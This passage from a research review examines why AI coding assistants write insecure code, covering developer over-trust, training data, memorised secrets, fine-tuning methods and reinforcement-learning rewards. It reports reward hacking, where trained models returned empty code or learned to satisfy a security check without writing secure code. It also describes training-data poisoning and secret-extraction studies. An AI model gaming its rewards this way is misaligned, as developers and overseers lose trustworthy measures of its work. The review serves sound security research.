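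Asare and colleagues also ran a trial with Copilot, in which 25 students and professionals did two programming tasks in C. According to Jost and colleagues, the participants' solutions to the harder task were more secure with Copilot, and the trial found no effect on the easier task.

All these trials tested assistants that suggest code or answer questions, so the results may not apply to coding agents. An agent can change a dozen files before its user sees any of them, which gives the user fewer chances to reject a bad line. But the agent can also read the rest of the project and run a security scanner.

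### Four kinds of over-trust

The briefing paper *Insecure by design?* (Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, 2026, *Computers & Security*) warns that developers trust generated code too much and often treat working code as good enough. But over-trust can mean several things, and each needs its own measure.

| What people may mean by over-trust | What would measure it |
|---|---|
| Believing that unsafe code is safe | The developer's own rating, compared with an expert's check |
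| Not reading the code | Screen recordings of what the developer looked at before accepting it |
| Reading the code and missing the flaw | A planted flaw, and questions about what the developer noticed |
| Handing over a decision the developer would have made safely | The difference in flaws between random groups with and without an assistant |

Developers using current tools, including professionals, often wrongly believe that their code is safe, but so do developers working without AI. In Mousavi and colleagues' trial, three developers recognised that their connection code was insecure when they worked without Copilot, and one did with it. In the Gmail task, five recognised this without Copilot and two with it. These differences are in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' finding, but they are not statistically significant.

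Glas and colleagues cite interviews in which developers were confident that they could catch flaws in generated code, and say that the developers' performance did not match their confidence. Interviews measure what developers believe about their ability, so researchers would have to test the same developers on code with known flaws to establish the mismatch.

It is harder to tell whether developers who accept insecure code failed to read it or read it and missed the flaw. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh and colleagues, 2023) studied 30 professionals, using assistants designed to suggest insecure code. According to *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), those who used a chat-style tool that wrote whole blocks of code were more likely to submit insecure code than those who used line completion or no assistant. This shows that professionals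 accept bad suggestions, but not whether they read the code first. The remedy depends on which happened, since a reminder to read the code does not help someone who cannot recognise the flaw.

Over-trust affects the number of flaws most when developers let the assistant make decisions for them. The effect depends on whether the developer or the assistant would have decided better. In Perry and colleagues' encryption task, most people without the assistant avoided insecure code, so relying on it apparently did harm. In Jost and colleagues' trial, 40% of developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, so relying on Gemini probably helped.

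People can also trust an assistant too little. In late 2023, Yardim and colleagues recorded the screens of 21 computer science students as they wrote a website's registration page. Among other advice, ChatGPT recommended that one student use bcrypt, a slow and secure password hash. The student followed all of the advice except the hashing, and later said they would have stored the password securely at a real company. Another student also ignored ChatGPT's advice to hash passwords while trying to get the program to work. Researchers who looked only at the finished code might have blamed the assistant.

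### Remedies tested on developers

Telling developers to think about security is the best-supported intervention. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), which predates these assistants, found that no participant without a security instruction thought passwords needed secure storage. Yardim and colleagues repeated the task. They told some participants to store passwords securely, some to use an AI tool and some to do both, and gave the rest neither instruction.

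Among the students, four of the five who received both the AI and security instructions submitted hashed passwords. Two of the five told only to use AI did so, as did one of the six told only about security. None of the five who received neither instruction did. These groups are tiny, and most of the students who failed never got the program to store anything. But in a second study with 80 freelance developers, the security instruction significantly improved the results, and also telling people to use AI did not weaken that effect.

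A general instruction to consider security may work best when developers already know roughly what it requires. Jost and colleagues asked all their participants to consider security, and Mousavi and colleagues told all of theirs that it would be assessed, but most participants missed less familiar protections. Only seven of the 44 developers in the Copilot trial mentioned security in their prompts, and five had copied the words from the task description. One of the other two asked Copilot for a security review and received relevant advice, but finished without acting on it.

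Warnings have also had limited success. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave most of 76 freelance developers a ChatGPT-like assistant that recommended MD5 for passwords. They tested security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions and official guidelines. All three raised awareness of security, but 32% of the developers who received a warning still accepted weak code, often with confidence. How much the warning helped depends on how many would have accepted weak code without it. If 80% would have, the warning prevented more than half of the mistakes.

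Asking the assistant to check its own work looks more promising for some flaws. After their trial, Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of the developers' conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 insecure protocol settings and the one case of accepting any certificate, but added the missing server-name check in only 42% of cases. In the Gmail task, it did not mention three of the missing protections. The researchers made these requests themselves, so the test did not measure whether developers would ask for a review or use the result.

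None of these trials tested the effect of requiring a second developer to review the code. The evidence on review comes from real projects, where less review was associated with more later changes to agents' code but may not have caused them.

Some mistakes have a more practical cause than misplaced trust. Two students in Yardim and colleagues' lab study started with ChatGPT's recommendation to use bcrypt, but one could not install it and the other did not want an external library. Both asked for a method without one, and ChatGPT offered the weaker SHA-256. One version also did not add random data to each password. A project template with a secure password library already installed would have helped the student who could not install bcrypt, while a warning might not have.

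## What models learn from insecure training data

Models learn from public code, which contains many hardcoded passwords and a lot of weak cryptography. Many researchers consider this the main reason that models write insecure code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, traces the problem to the pretraining data.

This explanation can refer to three different processes.

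| Process | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Repeats a particular string from its training data | Suggests a stranger's API key |
| Imitation | Follows a practice that is common in its training data | Chooses MD5 for passwords in a new project |
| Continuation | Copies insecure code that is already in the user's project | Builds a query by joining strings because the function above does |

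Each process needs a different remedy. AI companies could delete secrets from the training data to prevent memorisation, and filter out insecure code to reduce imitation. But filtering might not prevent continuation, because a model trained only on secure code might still learn to match the code around the gap it has to fill.

### Secrets that models remember

In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether Copilot and five other code completion tools would reveal secrets from their training data. They made 900 prompts by removing hardcoded secrets from GitHub files.

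| Copilot's suggestions | Number |
|---|---|
| All suggestions | 8,127 |
| Looked like a secret | 2,702 |
| Also appeared on GitHub | 200 |
| Matched the secret removed from the prompt | 103 |
| Worked when the researchers tried them | 2 |

More than 92% of the strings that looked like secrets did not appear on GitHub. Copilot probably made most of them up, although some could have come from files since deleted.

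The researchers tried only three types of key, all for test environments. The two keys that worked were examples that Stripe, a payment company, publishes in its documentation, so nobody had leaked them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) misreads this result when it reports that code completion tools exposed thousands of credentials from training code, including at least two that were still valid. The original study shows that Copilot could repeat real strings from GitHub, but it doesn't show that Copilot revealed a working private key.

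Newer models also memorize some secrets. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and DeepSeek with prompts designed to bring out private data. In 400 test cases about secret keys, it confirmed an average of eight keys per OpenAI model and six per DeepSeek model. Two researchers checked the matches by hand to exclude documentation and test data, which should have ruled out cases like the Stripe keys. However, the prompts included realistic sample values, so the models may have copied some of the keys from the prompts instead of memorizing them in training.

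Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, obtained one to three keys each from GPT-Codex 5.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-27B, and found all of them on GitHub. A model is extremely unlikely to produce a long random key by chance, so the keys were probably in the models' training data. But Zhao and colleagues do not say how many attempts the extraction took, and they did not test the keys, which may have expired or been public examples.

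Models memorise some keys much more easily than others. In a controlled test, Zhao and colleagues trained three small models on code containing 100 of their own keys from each of five companies. With simple prompts, the models reproduced 51 to 59 of the Google keys but 4 to 14 of the OpenAI keys. *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs* offers a possible explanation. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and some keys that look random letter by letter are much less random as a sequence of tokens.

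Memorised keys are probably a small part of the leak problem. GitGuardian finds millions of new secrets in public commits every year, so an attacker would do better to search GitHub directly. Memorisation matters more if the owner deleted a key from GitHub without revoking it, or if the model was trained on private code. But these studies confirm keys by finding them on GitHub, so they would miss those cases.

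A real key in generated code does not show that the model memorised it, because the key may have come from the user. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched a collection of conversations about code and found 34 distinct API keys, some of which still worked, across 84 conversations.

### Do models imitate common flaws?

Most of the evidence that models imitate insecure code in their training data is indirect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% were vulnerable and the models made broadly the same errors. It concludes that the errors come from shared training data. That is plausible, but models might also make the same errors because the prompts left out the same details, or because companies fine-tune their models in similar ways.

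*Broken by Default* (2026) suggests that models learned to leave out a memory safety check in C from online code, which mostly lacks it. A C program that needs space for a list often multiplies the number of items by the size of each one. If the result is too large for the computer to represent, it can wrap around to a small number, and the program then reserves too little memory. Models often left out the check that prevents this, even when the prompt told them to guard against it. The paper did not test its explanation by comparing models with different training data.

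A model can also repeat a common insecure practice more often than it appears in the training data. Suppose 60% of public examples of a task use an insecure method and the rest use a secure one. A model that matched those proportions would write the insecure version 60% of the time, but a model that always chose the more likely version would write it every time. If the insecure share fell to 40%, the second model would always write the secure version.

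The best test would be to train the same model twice, once on all the available code and once with the insecure code removed. Xia and Alalfi tried this on a small scale in *Taught by the Flawed* (2025). They scanned 113,811 Python functions with Bandit, a free security scanner, which flagged 6,965 of them (6%) for problems such as using MD5 or hardcoding credentials. They then trained one copy of a small model on all the functions and another on only the unflagged ones.

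Xia and Alalfi gave each copy five tasks. Both produced mostly broken code, and the researchers could compare security only on the database task. The copy trained on all the functions built the query by joining strings, while the copy trained on the filtered functions used safer placeholders, although its code also needed corrections. One pair of answers could easily differ by chance, and the researchers call the evidence weak. Both copies also started from CodeT5, a model already trained on code, so the filter affected only the later training.

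No experiment seems to have filtered insecure code out of a capable model's pretraining data. Such an experiment would be expensive, and its result would depend on the scanner used to find the insecure code. A scanner that missed most of it would make filtering look less useful than it could be.

### SVEN

Teaching a finished model to prefer secure code takes far fewer resources than training a new one. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) presents a method for this called SVEN. It used 803 pairs from GitHub, each showing a function before and after a security fix. The pairs covered nine types of flaw, and about a quarter involved SQL injection.

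SVEN leaves the model itself unchanged. It trains a prefix, a set of numbers about 0.1% as large as the model, which the model processes before the user's code. One prefix steers the model towards secure code and another towards insecure code. Training adjusts the prefixes to make this total as small as possible:

L = L<sub>LM</sub> + w<sub>CT</sub> L<sub>CT</sub> + w<sub>KL</sub> L<sub>KL</sub>

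The first term falls as each prefix makes its own version of the changed code more likely. L<sub>CT</sub> falls as that version becomes less likely under the opposite prefix relative to its own. L<sub>KL</sub> measures how much a prefix alters the model's predictions for the unchanged code, so keeping it small helps preserve the model's ordinary programming ability. The weights w<sub>CT</sub> and w<sub>KL</sub> set the balance between security and function.

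The table shows the results for CodeGen, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters.

| | Secure programs | Ordinary problems solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.1% | 14.0% |
| With the secure prefix | 92.3% | 11.7% |
| With the insecure prefix | 36.8% | 12.5% |

With the secure prefix, the model solved about a sixth fewer problems on the first attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, the difference almost disappeared (41.0% against 41.6%). He and Vechev measured security and function on different tasks, so the results do not show how many of the secure programs also worked.

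The insecure prefix is the clearest evidence that models can learn flaws from examples. It used the same functions and method as the secure prefix, but taught the model to prefer insecure code. However, SVEN's training concentrated on the lines that made each function insecure. In pretraining, such lines are scattered through a huge amount of other code, so their effect could be much weaker. An attacker could try to teach a model the same preference by planting insecure examples in public code that a company later uses for training.

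### SafeCoder

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduces SafeCoder, a fine-tuning method that mixes ordinary examples with 1,268 security examples covering 25 flaw types. Training makes the model more likely to generate the secure version of each program and less likely to generate the insecure version.

| Secure programs | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With SafeCoder |
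|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% |
| Phi-2 | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% |

This is close to the security "for free" that He and colleagues describe. On HumanEval, a common programming test, all six models' first-attempt success rates were 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. On another test, four models scored about the same, one did worse and one did better.

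All these models are small and old by late-2026 standards. Companies may already train their current models in a similar way, in which case repeating that training would help less.

### Could the models already write the safe version?

The original CodeGen model wrote secure code 59% of the time, so it could often produce the safe version without extra training. SVEN's training set had only 803 examples, which also suggests that the method mostly changed which version the model tended to write. Learning to program securely from so few examples would be much harder than learning to choose between two versions the model could already write.

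This argument is weaker for flaws with a simple, repetitive fix. SVEN's data had about 200 pairs for SQL injection, which may be enough to teach a model to use placeholders even if it had rarely seen them before. Flaw types missing from the extra training are a better test, because the examples could not have taught the model how to fix them.

| Secure programs, for flaw types not in the extra training | Without | With |
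|---|---|---|
| SVEN, 4 flaw types | 53.4% | 77.1% |
| SVEN, 13 other flaw types | 49.1% | 57.3% |
| SafeCoder, StarCoder-1B | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| SafeCoder, CodeLlama-7B | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| SafeCoder, Phi-2 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| SafeCoder, Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 67.4% |

SVEN's gain on the first four types included hardcoded credentials, so CodeGen must have learned from its original training data how to avoid some of them. But SafeCoder made little difference to three of its four models, and the gain on SVEN's other 13 types was small. So the extra training did not teach a general preference for secure code. A company using this approach would probably need examples of each kind of flaw it wanted to prevent.

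*Broken by Default* offers further evidence that models can recognise flaws they write. Five models reviewed their own vulnerable code and detected 70 of 89 flaws. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how often they flagged safe code, since a model that called everything vulnerable would have detected all 89.

If models can often write the safe version already, insecure public code only partly explains why they write the insecure one. They may have learned the insecure version from that code, but companies can change which version a model tends to write without replacing the pretraining data.

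### Insecure code already in the project

The clearest evidence that models continue the patterns in surrounding code comes from the database task in the original Copilot study. Almost all of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable when the file contained an unsafe query elsewhere, and none had the flaw when it contained a safe query.

He and Vechev repeated this experiment with CodeGen, including the changes to the surrounding code. The original model's security varied between versions of the task, as Copilot's had. With SVEN's secure prefix, every program in every version was secure, so training can apparently make a model ignore bad examples in the file. But the task tested SQL injection, the flaw with the most examples in SVEN's training data, and the result might not hold for other flaws.

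*SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI coding tools, used a much wider range of flaws and got a different result. It showed models either the vulnerable or the repaired version of 200 functions, covering 75 types of flaw, with the same instructions. Models that saw the repaired version reproduced the flaws at least as often as those that saw the vulnerable one.

The choice of examples might explain the disagreement. A safe query is an obvious example to follow when writing another query in the same file, but many repairs change only a small detail that a model could easily overlook. The functions in *SoK* also came from BigVul, a collection of vulnerabilities in real projects. He and Vechev found that some BigVul repairs also reorganise code in ways unrelated to security, while others make sense in only one project. They checked the repairs by hand before using any to train SVEN.

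Neither experiment tested a current coding agent, which may read dozens of files before it writes anything. Researchers could make two copies of a project, one with only safe database queries and one with only unsafe queries, and ask an agent to add the same feature to both. They could also vary the share of unsafe queries, since most real projects probably contain a mixture.

### Why weak cryptography is a problem for the theory

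Copilot often chose weak cryptography for passwords in 2021. Models now usually avoid weak cryptography in Veracode's tests, and Gemini seems to have made password storage safer in the trial by Jost and colleagues. If models simply repeated whatever was common in public code, they should still choose weak cryptography often. The old code that uses MD5 is still online, so something other than that code must have changed.

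Written warnings against MD5, secure examples in fine-tuning and better algorithms in newer public code may all have helped, but companies rarely publish enough about their training to show which mattered most.

How often each flaw appears in training data could still explain some of the differences between flaws. Models do much worse on log injection than on weak cryptography, and code that writes unchecked text to a log may be far more common than code that hashes passwords with MD5. Cotroneo and colleagues compared Python functions and found that older models used weak cryptography about as often as people did or somewhat more, as we would expect if models imitate their training data. Researchers could test the frequency explanation with StarCoder, whose training data is public, by counting the secure and insecure versions of each pattern in the data and comparing those counts with the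 model's output.

*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) argues that models are weakest when security requires them to add something. In the study, models tried to fix insecure code. The best model succeeded 90% of the time, but 16% of all repairs removed the insecure pattern without adding the secure one. For example, a model might delete a call to MD5 and then store the password as plain text.

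This fits the difference between weak cryptography and log injection. A programmer can often fix weak cryptography by replacing one algorithm with another, but preventing log injection usually means adding a step that the program works without. Filtering the training data may not help much with flaws like log injection. If most public code leaves out the extra step, a strict filter would remove most examples of logging, and a lenient one would leave the insecure pattern in the data.

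## What training rewards leave out

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to leave out security steps even if all the code in its training data were secure, because a reward based only on whether the code works does not check for them.

### How tests can favour unsafe code

A typical round of training on one task has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions, for example eight.
2. A computer runs the tests and gives each solution a reward, such as 1 for passing and 0 for failing.
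3. The training program compares each reward with the others. In GRPO, a common method, it calculates an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose four of the eight solutions are safe and four are unsafe.

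| Reward | Safe solutions that pass | Unsafe solutions that pass | Average advantage, safe | Average advantage, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests only | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Half tests, half security | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | +0.77 | −0.77 |

In the first two rows, both versions earn the same reward, so the model could drift towards the unsafe one by chance. In the third row, a single extra failure is enough to push the model towards unsafe code. The last row assumes a perfect security check, which pushes the model towards safe code instead.

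Small differences in pass rates compound over many rounds of training. In a simpler kind of training, the model repeatedly learns to imitate its own solutions that passed. If safe solutions pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 95%, a model that starts out writing both equally often will write the safe version only about 37% of the time after ten rounds and 6% after fifty.

A safe version might fail more often because it needs a library that the test computer lacks, or because the test is too strict. This made-up example puts a visitor's name on a web page:

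```python
# insecure: a script in the name would run in other visitors' browsers
def greeting(name):
    return "<p>Hello, " + name + "</p>"

# safer: special characters become harmless codes
def greeting(name):
    return "<p>Hello, " + html.escape(name) + "</p>"

# the test
assert greeting("O'Brien") == "<p>Hello, O'Brien</p>"
```

The safer function turns the apostrophe into `&#x27;`. A browser displays that code as an apostrophe, but the test compares the raw text, so the safer function fails. If the test had used a name without an apostrophe, such as Ann, both versions would have passed.

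### The same model with and without a security reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, in three ways. One rewarded only passing tests, another rewarded only code in which a flaw detector found nothing, and the third, called REAL, combined the two rewards. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter version on two sets of tasks. SafeSQL contains database tasks prone to SQL injection, and SecCodePLT+ covers 17 types of flaw.

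| | Works | No flaw detected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SafeSQL (85 test tasks)** | | | |
| Before training | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Tests only | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Detector only | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Tests and detector | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| **SecCodePLT+ (164 test tasks)** | | | |
| Before training | 30% | 39% | 11% |
| Tests only | 78% | 35% | 29% |
| Detector only | 34% | 84% | 29% |
| Tests and detector | 76% | 83% | 62% |

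On SafeSQL, training with the tests-only reward almost eliminated secure code. Random drift is an unlikely cause, because the model wrote secure code 88% of the time before training, and drift would probably have reinforced that habit. In the two smaller versions of the model, the share of secure code also fell, from 54% to 5% and from 46% to 8%. The tests therefore seem to have favoured insecure code, although the researchers do not explain why.

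The effect was much weaker on SecCodePLT+, where the fall from 39% to 35% could be due to chance. The secure share of working programs was 37% both before and after tests-only training. This resembles the second row of the calculation, in which safe and unsafe solutions pass equally often. But for the two smaller models, the secure share of working programs fell from 39% to 27% and from 29% to 12%.

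Yao and colleagues designed their own detector to catch as many flaws as possible, so it may also flag some safe code. False alarms could make the tests-only model's final 6% too low, but they could explain the whole fall only if they became far more common during training. The 100% for the combined reward is less convincing, because Yao and colleagues used the same detector to train the model and to grade it.

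In early experiments on another set of tasks, the model trained with the detector-only reward learned to return empty code or just comments, which contain no flaws. This is called reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

### When a model learns to satisfy the security check

A security reward can also be gamed in less obvious ways. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the same model with different security rewards. Half the reward always came from ordinary tests. They then used tests that were not part of the training to measure how often the code both worked and was secure.

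| Source of the security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's detector | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| A model trained to score security | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| FALCON, which attacks the running program | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL's detector | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and the scoring model | 52.0% | 77.3% |

With the smaller model, the first two rewards kept rising while its results on separate tests got worse. The model was apparently learning to satisfy the check rather than to write secure code. Insecure code is less likely to pass FALCON because one model writes attacks, a computer runs them against the program, and fixed rules judge the results. FALCON can still miss a flaw that none of its attacks exposes.

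An ordinary scanner would be a poor source of rewards for some tasks. In the same study, CodeQL detected 34% of the insecure cases in one benchmark and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones. If a model were rewarded for passing that check, its insecure solutions would usually be rewarded too. Every reward in this experiment included security, so the experiment does not show how a model rewarded only for passing tests would have done on the same measure.

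### PurpCode

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) first trained models on worked examples that cite security rules, then used reinforcement learning. On security tasks, the model earned 1 for code in which Amazon's CodeGuru scanner found no flaw of at least medium severity, and 0 for code with such a flaw. A refusal without code earned 0.8. The researchers chose that value after a simpler reward taught the model to avoid flaws by writing no code. Other tasks rewarded code that passed its tests and useful answers to security questions.

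| PurpCode, 14 billion parameters | Original | After the examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, CyberSecEval | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Secure code, CodeLMSec | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| Working and secure code, CWEval (Python) | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Working code, HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| Working code, MBPP+ | 68.5% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

The model's general programming ability changed little, with one score slightly higher than before and the other slightly lower. By contrast, when the researchers applied SafeCoder's supervised method to the same model, its HumanEval+ score fell to 48.8%.

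The security gain is harder to judge. The score on CodeLMSec, which does not check whether the code works, more than doubled, but reinforcement learning made no difference on CWEval, which does check. The percentages suggest that CWEval had only 25 Python tasks, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The model gave secure answers to 97.3% of a set of harmless coding requests, up from 83.9%, so it did not simply refuse more often, although CodeGuru graded both that test and the training.

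### Newer security rewards

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, used a trained model instead of a scanner to judge security. Writing tests for the many tasks would have taken a lot of work, so they instead rewarded code that stayed similar in length and structure to the original model's answer. The share of secure code rose by 11% to 16%, and a combined measure of security and function rose by about 10%. Earlier methods had lowered the combined measure by 14% to 54%.

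Across four collections of known flaws, the judge in that study caught 81% of the vulnerable code, but only 59% of the code it flagged was vulnerable. A reward this inaccurate can still help on average, but Le and colleagues' results suggest that a model could eventually learn to exploit the reward's errors.

*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent based on Qwen 3.5, a more recent model with 35 billion parameters. A code change earned a reward of 1 if it passed both the functional and the security tests, 0.5 if it worked but was insecure, and less than zero if it failed both.

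| SecureVibe | Original | After supervised examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New web applications** | | | |
| Working | 33.7% | 47.7% | 51.0% |
| Working and secure | 18.5% | 32.2% | 33.9% |
| **New features in existing projects** | | | |
| Working | 58.3% | 62.0% | 60.7% |
| Working and secure | 13.3% | 12.7% | 14.0% |

Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. The share of working web applications that were secure rose from 55% to about 67% with the supervised examples and then stayed there. For features in existing projects, the share started and ended at 23%. One reason may be that the agent had fewer good solutions to learn from, since only about 15% of its attempts at these tasks during training earned the full reward, compared with 30% for web applications. The agent did not lose general ability, as its score on SWE-bench Verified, a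 test of fixing real software problems, rose from 60.9% to 63.4%.

A security reward also does nothing if the check never finds a flaw. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) added Bandit's findings to the reward, but Bandit found no problems in the paper's small evaluation, so the results do not show whether the security part of the reward had any effect.

### Repeated revision without any training

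Models can also make code less secure when users ask them to revise it. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with 10 pieces of C and Java code that had passed security scans and expert review. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction, with no human changes in between, producing 400 versions.

| Instruction | Flaws | Critical flaws |
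|---|---|---|
| Make the code more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |
| "Improve" the code in general | 67 | 14 |

The researchers report that critical flaws rose by 37.6% after five rounds, but they don't give the starting number. It can't be the count for the original code, which supposedly had no flaws. A clearer measure is the average number of flaws per version, which rose from 2.1 in the earliest rounds to 6.2 in the last three. In one case, GPT-4o removed a memory safety check in the first round to make the code faster. In another, it simplified a database function and removed the protection against SQL injection.

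Some decline is almost inevitable when the starting code is secure, because code without flaws has no room to improve. The code also became more complex, and people adding ten rounds of features might have introduced flaws too. A human comparison group would show how much of the decline was specific to the model.

This experiment shows the effect of pressure from the user's instructions, not of training, because GPT-4o did not change between rounds. Its earlier training may have made it too willing to give up a safety check for speed, but showing that would require running the same ten rounds with two versions of a model that differ only in their training reward. Yao and colleagues' three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder would be suitable.

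### What human raters prefer

Companies also train models on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. Raters might favour short code that runs over longer code with input checks, particularly if they don't notice that the checks are missing. Training would then push the model towards insecure code, even if no rater meant to favour it.

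In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked 18 developers to compare pairs of programs, including 207 pairs in which one program was secure and the other vulnerable. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The developers failed to identify the better program in 15% to 40% of cases, depending on whether the pairs tested correctness, efficiency or security. They tended to be more accurate than models on correctness but less accurate on efficiency and security.

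None of the developers reported low confidence in their security judgements, so a company could not easily remove the bad ratings by discarding uncertain ones. The developers spent an average of about nine minutes on each efficiency or security comparison, and raters who work faster would probably miss more flaws.

Random mistakes by raters would only weaken the reward for secure code. Raters would push a model towards insecure code only if they chose insecure code more often than the secure version, and the study does not show that they prefer short programs for this reason. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) assumes that people prefer code with few vulnerabilities. No study seems to have trained a model on ordinary people's ratings of code and then measured whether its code became less secure.

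### Do commercial models have this problem?

The argument is sound for a reward that never checks security, and the SafeSQL result shows that the harm can be severe. It is much less certain that such rewards explain the flaws in commercial assistants, because companies rarely publish the rewards they use. Wang and colleagues write that earlier methods for training coding agents mainly optimise for task completion, but they are describing published research, and companies may train their assistants differently.

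The average pass rate on Veracode's security test barely changed between July 2025 and July 2026, although models became much better at writing working code. This could mean that training rewards mostly ignored security, or that they rewarded avoiding security flaws other than those Veracode tests for. Reasoning models, which companies usually train with a lot of reinforcement learning, do slightly better on the test than other models. This is evidence against reinforcement learning making code much less secure in general, unless the reasoning itself offsets the harm.

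The newest models' gains on Veracode's test could have come from added security training, better base models, or better training examples. A company could run the same security tests on copies of a model saved before and after reinforcement learning to find out whether that stage helped.

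## Which study designs can separate the causes

Yao and colleagues could attribute a loss of security to the reward because they trained the same model with different rewards. Few other studies isolate one cause this way. Most examine code affected by a model's training, a developer's decisions and a project's rules, so several causes could explain the same result.

### How the causes combine

A flaw from an assistant reaches users only if the model suggests it and the developer then lets it through. The chance that it ships is therefore

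p = s × a

where s is the chance that the model suggests the flaw, and a is the chance that the developer accepts it once suggested. Training data and rewards affect s, while over-trust raises a.

In this invented example, a company switches to a safer model. Its developers notice that the model is usually right and start checking less.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the model suggests a flaw (s) | 40% | 25% |
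| Share of those flaws let through (a) | 30% | 60% |
| Tasks that ship with a flaw (p) | 12% | 15% |

The new model's suggestions contain far fewer flaws, but more flaws reach users. Switching to it would have helped only if developers had let through less than 48% of its flaws. A fixed-prompt test measures only the first row, and a scan of finished code measures only the last row.

Because the two chances multiply, the harm from over-trust depends on the model. The drop in checking added 7.5 percentage points with the new model (from 7.5% to 15%), but would have added 12 with the old one (from 12% to 24%).

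A rise in a, the share of flaws that developers let through, doesn't prove over-trust either. Suppose half of the old model's flaws were obvious, and developers let through 10% of those and 50% of the subtle ones, or 30% overall. If the new model produces a quarter as many obvious flaws but just as many subtle ones, developers will let through 42% of its flaws even if they check just as carefully. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the same flaws in the suggestions shown to both groups.

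### What the existing studies can isolate

The table compares the main designs by what they measure and which cause, if any, they can isolate.

| Study | Comparison | Unit | How AI authorship is known | How flaws are found | Cause it can isolate | Main confounder or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, database task | One model with different surrounding code | Program | Copilot wrote the suggestions | CodeQL | Existing code | One task |
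| Cotroneo and colleagues | Models' functions with people's | Function | Researchers generated the code | Semgrep | None | First drafts against finished code |
| Asare and colleagues | Copilot's code with people's at the same point | Place in a file | Researchers generated the code | Match with the flaw or its fix | None | Only places where people had failed |
| GitGuardian | Claude Code commits with the public baseline | Secrets per commit | Co-author line | Key formats and a filter | None | Different people, projects and commit lengths |
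| Kraishan | Agents' pull requests with people's | Pull request | Agent labels | Text patterns | None | Different tasks |
| Schreiber and Tippe | No human baseline | File | Comment crediting a tool | CodeQL | None | People may have written part of the file |
| Wang and colleagues | Code labelled AI with code labelled human | Vulnerability | Style detector | CVE records | None | Wrong labels |
| Georgia Tech SSLab | No human baseline | Vulnerability | Commit labels | Published advisories | None | Missing labels |
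| Deng and colleagues, repeated tasks | One agent with different instructions | Run | Researchers ran the agent | Return of a known flaw | Instructions | May miss new flaws |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Developers with and without Copilot | Solution | Random assignment | Manual review | Access to Copilot | Nearly everyone made some of the mistakes |
| He and Vechev | One model steered by secure or insecure examples | Program | Researchers generated the code | CodeQL | Training examples | Small, old model |
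| Yao and colleagues | One model with different rewards | Program | Researchers generated the code | Their own detector | Reward | Detector errors |
| Studies of tool adoption | Adopting projects with similar ones over time | Project and month | Settings files or labels | Scanner warnings | Adoption as a whole | Other changes at the same time |

Experiments in which the researchers changed one thing can isolate a cause, but comparisons of real commits and pull requests cannot, even when they measure the difference well.

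### Testing one model at each stage of training

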